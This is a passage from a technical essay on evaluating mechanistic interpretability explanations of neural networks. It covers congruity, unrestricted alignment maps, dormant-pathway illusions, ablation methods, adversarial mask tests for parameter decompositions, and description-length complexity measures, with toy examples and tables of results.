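Some of the rivals may be the same explanation in different notation. The XOR counts already exclude trivial differences, such as swapping the labels 0 and 1, but include changes of algorithm or location as separate explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a broader criterion, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

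Their test compares two networks without anyone having to write the interpretations down. It makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour, then measures how closely a linear function can turn one network's activations into another's. If the networks share an interpretation, each should be about as close to the other as to its own variants. The score, called congruity, is 1 when there is no difference in closeness and 0 when each network is always closer to its own variants.

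Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers that they had built by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Networks with the same design had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting designs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting designs, so the score also reflected how similar the designs were.

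They also tested language models on indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete text like "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" with "Anna". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this in two GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family of open models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

This is good evidence that the test can distinguish algorithms across networks. The test helps less with the XOR problem, because it compares networks and all 45,543 readings are of the same network. It also relies on knowing which parts are safe to alter. If many circuits can produce the behaviour, a part outside one circuit may belong to another.

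### The theorem on unrestricted alignment maps

The XOR researchers used simple alignment maps, which assigned variables to groups of neurons. DAS allows rotations, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction forbids going further. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, let the map be any invertible function on each layer. They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, on every possible interchange intervention, under five assumptions:

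- The inputs are countable, which means that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images both qualify.
- Every layer keeps inputs distinct, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- Every layer has, for each possible output, some activations that lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
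- The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights will, with probability one, meet the requirement that layers keep inputs distinct, provided that its activations are exact numbers rather than rounded ones. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time.

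1. Give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate in the transformed layer, and leave at least one coordinate free.
2. Give each set of activations that can arise in the layer its own serial number, and write that number in every coordinate. There are enough real numbers to do this because the inputs are countable. Each coordinate now identifies the input, so the value of any variable can be worked out from it.
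3. Consider what a swap does. If the base has serial number 17 and the source has 42, the swapped coordinate reads 42 and the others still read 17. No ordinary run produces such a mixture, so the map back to real activations is still undefined there.
4. Define it. The mixture reveals both inputs, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer after the swap. Send the mixture to some unused set of activations from which the network gives that answer. Such activations always exist, because each output has uncountably many and ordinary runs use only countably many.

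In the three-number adder, the two hypotheses about the network's internal state predicted 14 and 12 after the swap. One unrestricted map can send the mixture to activations that produce 14, and another can send it to activations that produce 12. Both hypotheses therefore score 100% on the same adder, regardless of what it stores.

The map does all the computation. The network only has to represent different inputs differently and be able to produce every answer. This also undermines the idea of equivalent interpretations, because if every network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it, then all those algorithms are equivalent by Sun and Toneva's criterion. Any useful notion of equivalence has to restrict which maps are allowed.

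### How far trained maps bear the theorem out

Gradient descent may not find a map even when one has been proven to exist, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing power. The weakest left the neurons as they were, the next was the linear map of DAS, and the strongest were reversible neural networks, which can transform activations nonlinearly and be run backwards exactly. Adding layers or width to a reversible network makes the map more complex.

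On the equality task, which asks whether w = x and y = z are both true or both false, linear maps worked well in the network's early layers and much less well in the third. With a ten-layer reversible map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The difference between layers, which a researcher would naturally take as a clue to where the network stores the two equalities, therefore depended on the choice of map. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

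The results for language models were more extreme. The algorithm for indirect object identification had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the person named first or second. The researchers looked for this variable in the middle layer of each of four Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models had learned the task. Yet a reversible map reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised versions of all four, and its IIA on the two smallest models was higher before training than after.

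An untrained model gets ordinary inputs wrong, so it fails the theorem's fifth assumption. The experiment worked anyway. The proof suggests this is because swapping values between two different inputs creates a mixture that ordinary runs never produce, and the map can assign any answer to that mixture. IIA measures only what happens after swaps, so a model can score 100% on it without being able to do the task.

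Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The model with 410 million parameters started to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was close to perfect throughout, even before the first step. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end, improving roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. A score from the eight-layer map alone would not have shown this change.

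Trained maps still fall short of what the theorem allows. One candidate for the equality task stores the identity of w, and its IIA stayed near 50% even with the ten-layer map. When the researchers cut the training set from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, the map exceeded 99% on those same swaps, which suggests that it could memorise a short list but had too little capacity for the full problem. In the trained network, inputs that agree on both equalities have very similar activations, so a map has to detect small differences to recover w.

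The search can also fail for unrelated reasons. The researchers found no good alignment on one of five retrained copies of the 410-million-parameter model, although that copy had learned the task. They suspect they had not tuned the search well enough. In one of the smallest models, the map's loss stayed flat for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly, so someone who stopped early would have rejected a candidate that later passed. Scores from a powerful map are therefore weak evidence either for or against a candidate.

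### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

Linear maps can mislead as well. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and colleagues argued that swapping values along a direction can change the output as predicted by activating a dormant pathway, one that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

Two neurons are enough to show how. Suppose a network simply has to output its input x, and does so through a direct connection from input to output. It also has two neurons in a hidden layer:

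h₁ = x

h₂ = 0

output = x + 2·h₂

The neuron h₁ stores x, but nothing uses its value. The output depends on h₂, but h₂ never changes, so neither neuron helps produce the answer.

Suppose someone proposes that the direction v = (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two neurons, carries x. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the activations are (1, 0) and (5, 0), and their components along v are 0.71 and 3.54. Replacing the first component with the second adds 2 to each neuron, which gives (3, 2). The direct connection still supplies the base's value of 1, so the output is 1 + 2·2 = 5, as the hypothesis predicts. The same calculation works for every base and source, so the IIA is 100%.

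| Intervention (base 1, source 5) | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Swap along v | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Swap h₁ only | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Swap h₂ only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Swap both neurons | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the component along v | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Set both neurons to zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Swapping both neurons replaces all of the layer's information about x but doesn't change the output, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the layer carries x to the output. The swap along v works only because it mixes information from h₁ into h₂, creating a state that no input produces.

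Removing the direction v doesn't expose the error. The removal also pushes h₂ away from its usual value, so the output drops to 0 for every input, as though v were essential. Intervening on the whole plane does expose the error, as does intervening on just the part of v that the output reads. In this network that part is h₂, and swapping it replaces 0 with 0, so the output doesn't change.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied to Makelov's group in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, they argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* highlights another of their arguments, that a direction found by DAS still allows people to predict and control the network. (Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, is an author of both the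 original paper and the reply.)

Setting the component along v makes the network output 5, so v is useful for controlling the output. But a decomposition is supposed to describe how the network gets from 5 to 5 when nobody intervenes, and v has no role in that. A loss function for decompositions should therefore count the dormant pathway as an error, which requires wider swaps as well as narrow ones.

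### Linear maps only

Restricting the map to linear functions is the most common defence, and Sutter and colleagues tested it directly. They trained small networks to decide whether condition q holds along with at least one of conditions p and r, a task with two natural algorithms. One algorithm computes "p and q" and "q and r" and checks whether either is true. The other computes "p or r" and combines it with q. They used interchange interventions during training to force each network to store the intermediate values of one algorithm in its second layer. They then examined the network from that layer onwards to see which algorithm it appeared to use.

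| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Map | IIA of that algorithm | IIA of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| "p and q" or "q and r" | Linear | about 1.00 | about 0.75 |
| "p and q" or "q and r" | Reversible network | near 1.00 | near 1.00 |
| q and "p or r" | Linear | about 1.00 | about 0.65 |
| q and "p or r" | Reversible network | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while reversible maps distinguished the two algorithms barely or not at all. This is the clearest case for restricting the maps to linear ones, but the test favoured them because training had placed each intermediate value in its own set of neurons, where a linear map can easily find it.

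The restriction to linear maps assumes that the network stores variables in linear subspaces, and there are known exceptions. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which recurrent networks stored sequences non-linearly and language models placed the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A linear map may still work for a circle, because the circle lies in a plane and the map can swap the whole plane. But a linear map may be unable to separate two variables that a network stores in the same curved shape, and a correct explanation would then get a low score.

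Requiring linearity still leaves more than one candidate. The direction v in the dormant example is linear, and the 159 perfect alignments for XOR did not need rotations. On indirect object identification, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

### Charging for the complexity of the map

A softer alternative is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. This would lower the score of the eight-layer map that fitted an untrained model and favour the simpler maps that worked after training. It assumes that a network stores the variables it uses in a form that a simple map of the chosen type can decode.

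No measurement of the network can determine how heavily to penalize a map's complexity, and the same is true of the other weights in the loss. Sutter and colleagues call this trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity the non-linear representation dilemma, and they have no principled way to resolve it.

Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can compute a variable that the network never uses. Proposed remedies included measuring how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and penalising its description length. None settled the argument. Plotting is probably the most transparent choice for alignment maps as well, since a curve of IIA against map size lets readers decide how heavily to penalise larger maps.

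### Held-out inputs

Ordinary held-out data is too easy a test, even though the map in the proof is a giant lookup table and ought to fail on inputs it has never seen. All the main results above come from held-out data, including the 100% on untrained language models and the near-perfect scores in the table for the wrong algorithm.

For indirect object identification, the training and test sets contained different sentences but the same names. When the researchers used different names in each set as well, the reversible map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the reversible map remained perfect and the linear map still did reasonably well. Separating the names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, which using different sentences alone had not done.

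This test assumes that the network stores the variable in the same way whatever the names are. That is plausible for a general rule about who gave something to whom. But a network could treat common and rare names differently, and a correct account of the common ones would then fail the test. What to hold out also has to depend on the explanation. The test needs new names if the variable is supposed to be independent of names, and new sentence lengths if it is supposed to be independent of length.

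### A baseline from an untrained network

The remaining remedy is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights and report both scores. If the untrained copy scores equally well, the score comes from the map and the architecture rather than training. This comparison would have immediately revealed the problem with the 100% score on indirect object identification, and it also detects the milder inflation that DAS can produce in wide layers.

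However, comparing scores with a baseline doesn't show which of two explanations of the same trained network is right. With reversible maps, both algorithms in the table score close to 1.00, and random networks often score above 0.80 for either algorithm on that task. Both explanations beat the baseline by a similar amount, although only one is right.

Subtracting the baseline also discounts structure that an untrained network already has, even when the trained model uses it. For example, a transformer's residual stream passes information about each word from layer to layer even when the weights are random, and a trained model may rely on this copying. An explanation that correctly describes the copying would gain little over the baseline. Reporting both scores is safer than reporting only the difference.

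Even with all four precautions, a test that swaps only the places named in a candidate can leave rivals tied. For example, a neuron may belong to only one of two circuits among the 85 that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. If the neuron is irrelevant, the full network will still compute XOR without it, but if it is necessary, the network won't. Deleting the neuron from the full network would show which claim is false.

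## Checking the parts a decomposition leaves out

Anyone who proposes that ten parts of a network produce a behaviour also implies that the other parts don't matter. Swapping values in the ten parts can't test this, because the rest of the network keeps running as usual. Méloux and colleagues call this implication a strong empirical claim that needs its own test, and point out that most existing measures of causal abstraction take the researcher's list of relevant variables as given. They add a dummy variable to the explanation to stand for everything in the network that the alignment map leaves out. The experimenter intervenes on the dummy variable along with the named ones, and the output shouldn't depend on it. In their comparison, only causal metrics that included such a test reliably distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones.

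The omission term O(D) in a loss function needs the same kind of test. The experimenter removes the supposedly irrelevant parts, runs the network and measures how much the output changes. However, a candidate can pass with one method of removal and fail with another.

### What to put in place of a removed part

Later layers take a part's output as input, so an experimenter who removes the part must replace its output. The replacement can be zero (zero ablation), the output's average over many inputs (mean ablation), or its value on another, randomly chosen input (resample ablation).

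An invented network with three parts shows how these differ. Part A always outputs 5. Part B outputs 1 or −1, equally often, and part C outputs 0 or 2, equally often. The network computes

output = A + B² + C

The table gives the average size of the change in the output when each part is removed.

| Part removed | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
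| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three methods show that C matters, but they disagree about A and B. A is 5 on every input, so replacing it with its average or a resampled value changes nothing, and a candidate that leaves A out passes two of the three tests. Yet without A, the network's answers would be too low by 5. Zero ablation detects the omission, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which parts process the input, because it makes A look like the most important part even though A doesn't respond to the input.

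Only the sign of B varies, and the sign has no effect on the output. Zero and mean ablation still change the output because they set B to 0, a value it never takes. Resampling avoids this mistake, but it can miss real effects in a small test. Half of the replacements for C equal its original value, so a test with three replacements has a one-in-eight chance of showing no change.

Zero ablation tests whether the network needs a part to be present, and resampling tests whether it needs the part to respond to the input. A decomposition that is supposed to reproduce the network's outputs by itself must pass the zero-ablation test.

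Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent in their language model that behaves much like A. After the text "<u, v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. Three output subcomponents in the last attention layer seemed to be involved. Removing two of them lowered the probability only to 0.498, but removing the third essentially destroyed the prediction. The researchers suspect that the third mainly sets the typical size of later activations and has no sophisticated role.

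They also argue that removing pieces of the weights avoids having to choose a replacement activation. This is only partly true, because multiplying a subcomponent by zero has the same effect as replacing its output with zero. A subcomponent whose output is nearly constant will therefore still look essential.

The choice of ablation also changes published scores, as the circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* showed. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues shows the same sensitivity. They measured the model's loss on held-out text after treating the subcomponents in different ways:

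| Treatment of the subcomponents | Loss | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Keep all of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Partly remove the unimportant ones at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Keep only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Multiply each one by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Keep only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far through its training the original model was when it had the same loss. Every row except the first leaves out the remainder Δ, the part of the weights that the subcomponents don't cover. The percentages exaggerate the differences because a model improves slowly late in training, so an increase in loss of just 0.01 lowers the percentage by almost 18 points.

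Partly removing the subcomponents that the decomposition treats as unimportant gives a lower loss than removing them completely (2.84 compared with 2.94), so together they still do something useful.

### Masks between a part's importance and 1

Partial removal uses masks, the numbers from 0 to 1 that multiply each part. The decomposition gives every part a causal importance g on every input, and Bushnaq and colleagues use it to limit how far the experimenter may turn that part down:

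m = g + (1 − g)·r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 always has a mask of 1, so it stays intact. A part with an importance of 0 can have any mask, and one with an importance of 0.3 can have any mask from 0.3 to 1. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0. If the experimenter had to leave it intact, a decomposition could hide part of the computation there.

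The experimenter then compares the outputs of the masked network with those of the original. There are two ways to choose r:

O_random(D) = average over x and r of KL( N(x) ‖ N_m(x) )

O_adversarial(D) = maximum over r of the average over x of KL( N(x) ‖ N_m(x) )

N is the original network and N_m is the network with masks. The random version draws each r uniformly between 0 and 1. The adversarial version uses gradient ascent to search for the values of r that maximize the divergence. If a step takes a value below 0 or above 1, the search resets it to the nearest limit. The search may not find the worst combination, so the true maximum divergence can be higher than the reported one.

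Random masks can miss a serious fault because the harmful combinations may be rare. Suppose the output breaks only when five particular parts have masks below 0.1 and five others have masks above 0.9. A random draw meets all ten conditions once in ten billion attempts. Removing all ten parts together won't reveal the problem either, because five of them have to stay on.

This also happens in practice. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions without an adversary, an adversary could afterwards find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random. They also report that using the importances as masks easily gives almost perfect reconstruction if training rewards it. Such a result is therefore weak evidence that the decomposition has captured the computation.

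A decomposition can pass even the adversarial test by giving every part an importance of 1, which leaves only Δ to remove. A good score on omissions therefore means little unless we also know how many parts the decomposition counts as important.

### Why parts must be removable in every combination

Suppose that, on a certain input, part P adds 10 to the output and part Q subtracts 10. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a candidate that labels both irrelevant passes if the experimenter always removes every part labeled irrelevant at once. Removing only P or only Q changes the output by 10, and random masks change it by 3.3 on average. To pass under every permitted mask, the candidate must label both parts important on this input.

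A description should include P and Q even though the network gives the same answer without them, because the network does carry out both steps. Editing P will change the output, and someone relying on a shorter description that omits the two steps would not expect that. The case for omitting them is stronger if they belong to the same weight matrix and cancel on every input. Their sum is then zero, and a better decomposition would not have included them.

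Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, a decomposition that is a lookup table and can be built without looking inside the network. The person building it invents one part per input, which produces the right output by itself and has an importance of 1 on that input and 0 on all others. One more part, with an importance of 0 on every input, makes the parts sum to the original weights.

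A network with a single weight shows the problem. Suppose it multiplies its input by 3, and the decomposition has to cover three inputs. The lookup table has three parts, each with a weight of 3, and a leftover part with a weight of −6. The total is 3 + 3 + 3 − 6 = 3, as required. The table below shows what happens on the first input, where only the first part is supposed to matter.

| Parts left on for the first input | Resulting weight |
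|---|---|
| All four | 3 |
| First only | 3 |
| First and second | 6 |
| First, second and third | 9 |
| First and leftover | −3 |

The first two rows are correct, so the decomposition looks perfect if an experimenter only tests keeping every part or removing all the unimportant ones. It also looks very simple, because only one part is important on each input. The other rows show that the supposedly unimportant parts can change the weight from 3 to anything between −3 and 9. The faithful decomposition has a single part with a weight of 3 that is important on every input, and it passes under all permitted masks.

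The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations of different inputs. Suppose one set of parts explains the network's output on one input and another set explains its output on a second. A network that keeps both sets and removes everything else should then give roughly the right output on both inputs. In the lookup table, keeping the parts for two inputs doubles the weight and spoils both answers. Without this property, a researcher who has explained a thousand prompts separately can't merge the results into an account of the whole network. (The requirement also discourages feature splitting, in which many narrow parts replace a broad one.)

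### Which parts predict "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues used a single prediction to show how much the choice of masks affects an explanation. After "The princess lost", their language model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. Even a simple prompt tends to activate hundreds of subcomponents, so they looked for the ones that contribute to this prediction. They kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importances for this prompt alone. The training rewarded a high probability for "her" and penalised high importances. The subcomponents left with importances above zero became the nodes of a graph, with links that show how strongly they influence one another.

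The researchers did this twice, getting a graph of six parts when they used the importances themselves as masks and 150 parts when they used both random and adversarial masks. They also built a graph of 160 parts for "his" after "The prince lost". The table gives the probability of the expected word under each kind of mask.

| Graph | Original model | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
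|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", 6 parts | 0.586 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her", 150 parts | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his", 160 parts | 0.512 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six parts do contribute to the prediction. Four of them carry the information that the princess is female from the word "princess" to the word "lost". The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. Removing one of the four from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his". The six parts also worked for "The lady lost", giving "her" a probability of 0.895 with the importances as masks, but only 0.275 with random masks.

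The adversarial result shows that the rest of the model contributes to the prediction and doesn't only interfere with these six parts. The adversary couldn't change the six parts, yet it reduced the probability of "her" to almost zero by adjusting the others. Using random masks to build the graph didn't solve the problem either. The resulting graph had 14 parts, and the adversary still pushed the probability below 0.0005.

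The 150-part graph is much more robust, but its 0.443 is lower than the model's own 0.586, so this graph must leave something out too. The adversary was also fairly weak, taking only four steps while the graph was being built, so a longer search might well reduce the figure further.

### Why a graph should not beat the model

The six-part graph gives "her" a higher probability than the model it is supposed to explain. The model gives other words a combined probability of 0.414, and a faithful explanation has to reproduce that too. Removing everything outside the graph removes parts that favour other words, which raises the probability of "her". It also removes parts that normally counteract those parts, but this second omission has no visible effect while the parts they counteract are also missing. The adversary exposes it by restoring the parts that favour other words without restoring the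 ones that counteract them.

A score based on the probability of the expected word would reward this overconfidence, as does the share of loss recovered, whereas KL divergence penalises it. We can calculate a minimum KL divergence from the table by treating the prediction as a choice between "her" and everything else. With random masks, the six-part graph's divergence from the original model is at least 0.78. The minimum for the 150-part graph is higher, at about 2, because it gives "her" a probability of 0.999.

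The larger graph is therefore also a poor copy of the model's prediction when no adversary is present, partly because training rewarded higher probabilities for "her" even above 0.586. When a graph outperforms the model, the cause may be missing parts, a badly chosen training target, or both. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues also allows training to target the model's full output distribution, which is better for explaining the model's uncertainty as well as its most likely word.

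Testing a graph on a contrasting prompt can also point to a default prediction. The researchers also found a six-part graph for "his" after "The prince lost". When they ran the princess prompt with only those six parts, the model predicted "his" again. Four of the parts seemed less specific to gender than their counterparts in the "her" graph. The researchers suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it. Someone who tested the graph only on the prince prompt could easily have labelled these parts "male".

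### Checking the masks against the full model

The adversary in the pronoun results could be creating strange states that have little to do with how the model works. The bracket prompt offers a way to check this. Bushnaq and colleagues found 158 parts involved in predicting the closing bracket after "<u, v", including five output subcomponents in layer 1, the second of the model's four layers. They removed those five from the full model and from the graph.

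| Where the researchers removed the five subcomponents | Probability of the closing bracket |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (full model) | 0.547 |
| Full model | 0.015 |
| Graph, adversarial masks | 0.021 |
| Graph, importances as masks | about 1.000 |

The full model clearly needs these subcomponents. The graph with adversarial masks shows nearly the same drop, whereas the graph with importances as masks shows no need for them. This is only one prompt, but it is good evidence for adversarial masks because both graphs are compared with the model's own behaviour.

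A smaller graph for the same prompt, with 14 parts, repeats the pattern from the pronoun example. It came from using only the importances as masks. It predicts the bracket correctly under those masks but fails completely under adversarial ones. It still shows some of the main pathways, so it may be a useful summary for someone who knows it is incomplete.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the published work on circuits. Earlier methods often learn a mask for each part and then use that mask as the ablation, so they never check what happens when the removed parts are partly on. The argument is plausible, but the direct evidence comes from a few prompts in one small language model.

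### How strong the adversary should be

An adversary does more damage the longer it searches. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this for their whole decomposition on 128 passages of 512 tokens each.

| Steps in the adversary's search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all of the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. After 20 steps, the model can still write text that isn't complete nonsense. After 320 steps, the adversary has done about 60% as much damage as setting all the matrices to zero, although it can only turn down parts labeled unimportant in the decomposition.

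The researchers don't think that a decomposition should withstand every possible adversary, because of superposition. A network can contain more circuits than neurons, and the circuits it isn't using on an input still add a little noise. Suppose there are 10,000 unused circuits and each adds either 0.01 or −0.01 to the output, with random signs. These contributions mostly cancel, and their total is typically around 1. But an adversary that removes all the negative ones leaves about 5,000 positive ones, which add up to 50. To be completely robust, the decomposition would have to count all 10,000 circuits as important on every input, even though none of them matters much, so a short and useful explanation would fail the test.

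To make this harder to exploit, Bushnaq and colleagues require the adversary to use the same r for a given part on every passage in the batch. Noise that is positive on one passage may be negative on the next, so no single r works well on all of them. A real fault in the decomposition is more likely to affect many passages. For graphs of single prompts, which have no other passages to share r across, they let the adversary control only the parts that were active on the original prompt and give the other parts random masks.

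The results in the table already include the sharing rule, so noise on individual passages doesn't fully explain the divergence of 40.2. Noise could still play some role, because the adversary can adjust tens of thousands of values and has only 128 passages to attack. Testing the same masks on new passages would help settle this. If the damage carried over, the fault would lie in the decomposition.

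Bushnaq and colleagues don't attribute the whole result to noise either. They say the decomposition is less robust than they would like and suspect that much higher robustness is possible. They also describe their search method as relatively primitive, so a better adversary might do the same damage in fewer steps.

The test may also be too strict because of how it divides the network. A single mechanism can consist of several rank-one subcomponents, and the adversary can turn one off while leaving the rest on. If the researchers had grouped these subcomponents first, the whole mechanism would have a single mask and the adversary would have fewer options. They don't yet know how much difference this makes in practice.

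Bushnaq and colleagues propose judging a decomposition by which parts users might realistically remove and on which inputs they would then run the network. For example, someone might want to erase a model's knowledge of biology by turning off the parts that matter only in biological contexts. The model should then behave as before on everything else. The decomposition is robust enough for this purpose if such an edit is unlikely to remove one of the harmful combinations of parts. Even if it did, the damage might be limited to a few inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the unused circuits are slightly involved in the computation, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful. They consider this a reasonable trade-off for a much shorter description.

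Under this standard, the same decomposition can be good enough for one user and not for another. A person who removes a few parts by hand is unlikely to find by chance a combination that took an adversary 160 steps to find. But someone who uses gradient descent to choose an edit is also searching the possible combinations, and could reach a harmful one. This user needs a decomposition that withstands an adversary at least as strong as the editing method.

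An adversarial score therefore needs to come with a description of the adversary. This should include the step size as well as the number of steps, because a search with smaller steps can adjust the masks more precisely. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend reducing the step size as the number of steps increases, so that their product stays at about 2. The description should also include how many inputs share the same r, because an adversary that can tailor its masks to each input has more noise to exploit.

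## Charging a decomposition for its complexity

A decomposition that marks every part as important on every input passes the adversarial test, so the complexity term K(D) must penalize it. Researchers can measure complexity in several ways.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Parts active on an average input | The length of the list they come from |
| Smooth substitutes for L0 | The strength of each active part, raised to some power | They can fall while the number of active parts stays the same |
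| Dictionary size | All the parts a reader would have to learn | How many parts matter at once |
| Rank | Independent pairs of read and write directions in a part | Unrelated jobs that share a direction |
| Number of edges | Claimed dependences between parts | How complicated each dependence is |
| Description length | Bits needed to write the explanation down | Anything outside the chosen description |

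### Counting parts and connections

L0 is the most common choice, but it depends on what counts as one part. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a transcoder latent for one MLP layer has 1,536 numbers, 768 for reading and 768 for writing. A subcomponent of one of the MLP's two weight matrices has 3,840, and the decomposition needs subcomponents from both matrices. They therefore compared the methods by active parts per module, by active parts needed to reconstruct an MLP's output, and by total weights in the active parts. At equal sparsity, their decomposition damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders did on all three measures. It no longer had a clear lead when they trained the methods on matching objectives, so part of the lead came from the training target.

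A search by gradient descent can use a smooth substitute for L0 that raises each part's importance g to a power p and adds up the results. Suppose a candidate can use either one part with an importance of 1 or two parts with an importance of 0.5 each. With p = 2, the penalty is 1 for the single part and 0.5 for the pair, so it favours spreading importance across parts. With p = 0.4, the penalty is still 1 for the single part but 1.52 for the pair, so it favours the single part, as L0 would. Large values of p are easier to optimise, according to the technical appendix from Goodfire, the company behind the decomposition. Training therefore starts at p = 2 and gradually lowers it to 0.4.

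Rank limits how much a single part can do, but not as tightly as it seems. If one piece of a matrix reads direction v₁ and writes u, and another reads v₂ and also writes u, their sum is

u·v₁ᵀ + u·v₂ᵀ = u·(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

which still has rank one. The two pieces could serve unrelated purposes on different inputs. L0 gives no reason to separate them, because the merged piece counts once whenever either of the originals would. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on frequently used parts to break up such mergers.

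Counting edges includes the claimed dependences in the measure of complexity. If the parts have a fixed order, a graph of six parts can have up to 15 edges and a graph of 150 parts up to 11,175, so two graphs with the same parts can differ greatly in complexity. But an edge counts once whether it stands for a simple addition or a complicated function.

### The cost of naming the active parts

L0 also ignores how many parts there are to choose from. Description length corrects this. Suppose a reader already has a numbered list of n parts and needs to know which k of them are active on an input. The number of possible sets is

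C(n, k) = n! / ( k! · (n − k)! )

A message of b bits can distinguish 2ᵇ possibilities, so naming which k of the n parts are active takes log₂ C(n, k) bits. With two active parts out of four, there are six possible sets, so naming the active parts takes about 2.6 bits.

On average, 205 of the language model's 9,972 live subcomponents (those left in use after training) are active at each position. Specifying which ones are active takes about 1,440 bits. A hypothetical decomposition with 150 active subcomponents out of 100,000 would have a lower L0 (the number active) but need a longer description, at about 1,620 bits.

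A common shortcut, k·log₂ n, reverses the ranking, giving 2,720 bits for the decomposition and 2,490 for the rival. These figures are too high because the shortcut also counts the bits needed to specify the order in which the message lists the parts, and that order carries no information.

For an SAE, the reader needs the coefficient of each active direction as well. At B bits per coefficient, the total is

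log₂ C(n, k) + k·B

If both candidates in the example required sending coefficients, the rival would require 55 fewer. Its total description would then be shorter, despite its longer list of names, once B exceeds about 3.3 bits. At B = 7 bits, the decomposition takes about 2,870 bits and the rival about 2,670, so which candidate is simpler can depend on the precision of the coefficients. A parameter decomposition needs no coefficients if its parts are simply on or off, because the weights and the input then determine how strongly each part acts.

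The list of parts also adds to the length of the description. Each live subcomponent contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, for a total of 15 to 38 million. The original matrices contain about 28 million, so the list may be no shorter than the weights themselves. At 16 bits per number, the list takes as many bits as naming the active parts at somewhere between 170,000 and 430,000 positions. Spread over billions of positions, those bits become negligible, and calculations often leave them out. The size of the list still matters to a human reader, because somebody has to study every part at least once. A score should therefore report that size even where it adds almost nothing to the bits per input.

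The formula treats all sets of k parts as equally likely. If some parts are more common than others, a better code uses shorter messages for common patterns. A part that is active on a fraction f of positions then costs

H(f) = −f·log₂ f − (1 − f)·log₂(1 − f)

bits per position. This is 0.81 bits for a part active a quarter of the time and nothing for a part that is always active, since the reader already knows it is on. L0 treats the always-active part as the most expensive of all.

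This difference bears on a reader's objection in the discussion of the announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues. The reader argued that a method that looks for rarely used parts might miss the most important circuits, because those might be useful on many tokens (the words and word pieces that a model processes). One of the researchers replied that the method had captured a general previous-token behaviour with two subcomponents that are active almost everywhere, but conceded that it would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer that were all always in use.

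### Scoring sparse autoencoders by description length

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposed choosing between SAEs by description length, the number of bits needed to send a network's activations to someone who already has the SAE's dictionary. The message needs to contain only the active directions and their coefficients. The paper used the upper bound L0·(B + log₂ D), where L0 is the number of active directions, D is the total number of directions, and B is the number of bits per coefficient. The table applies this bound to GPT-2, with B = 7.

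| What the sender uses | Active parts | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| An SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The raw activations | 768 | None needed | 5,376 |
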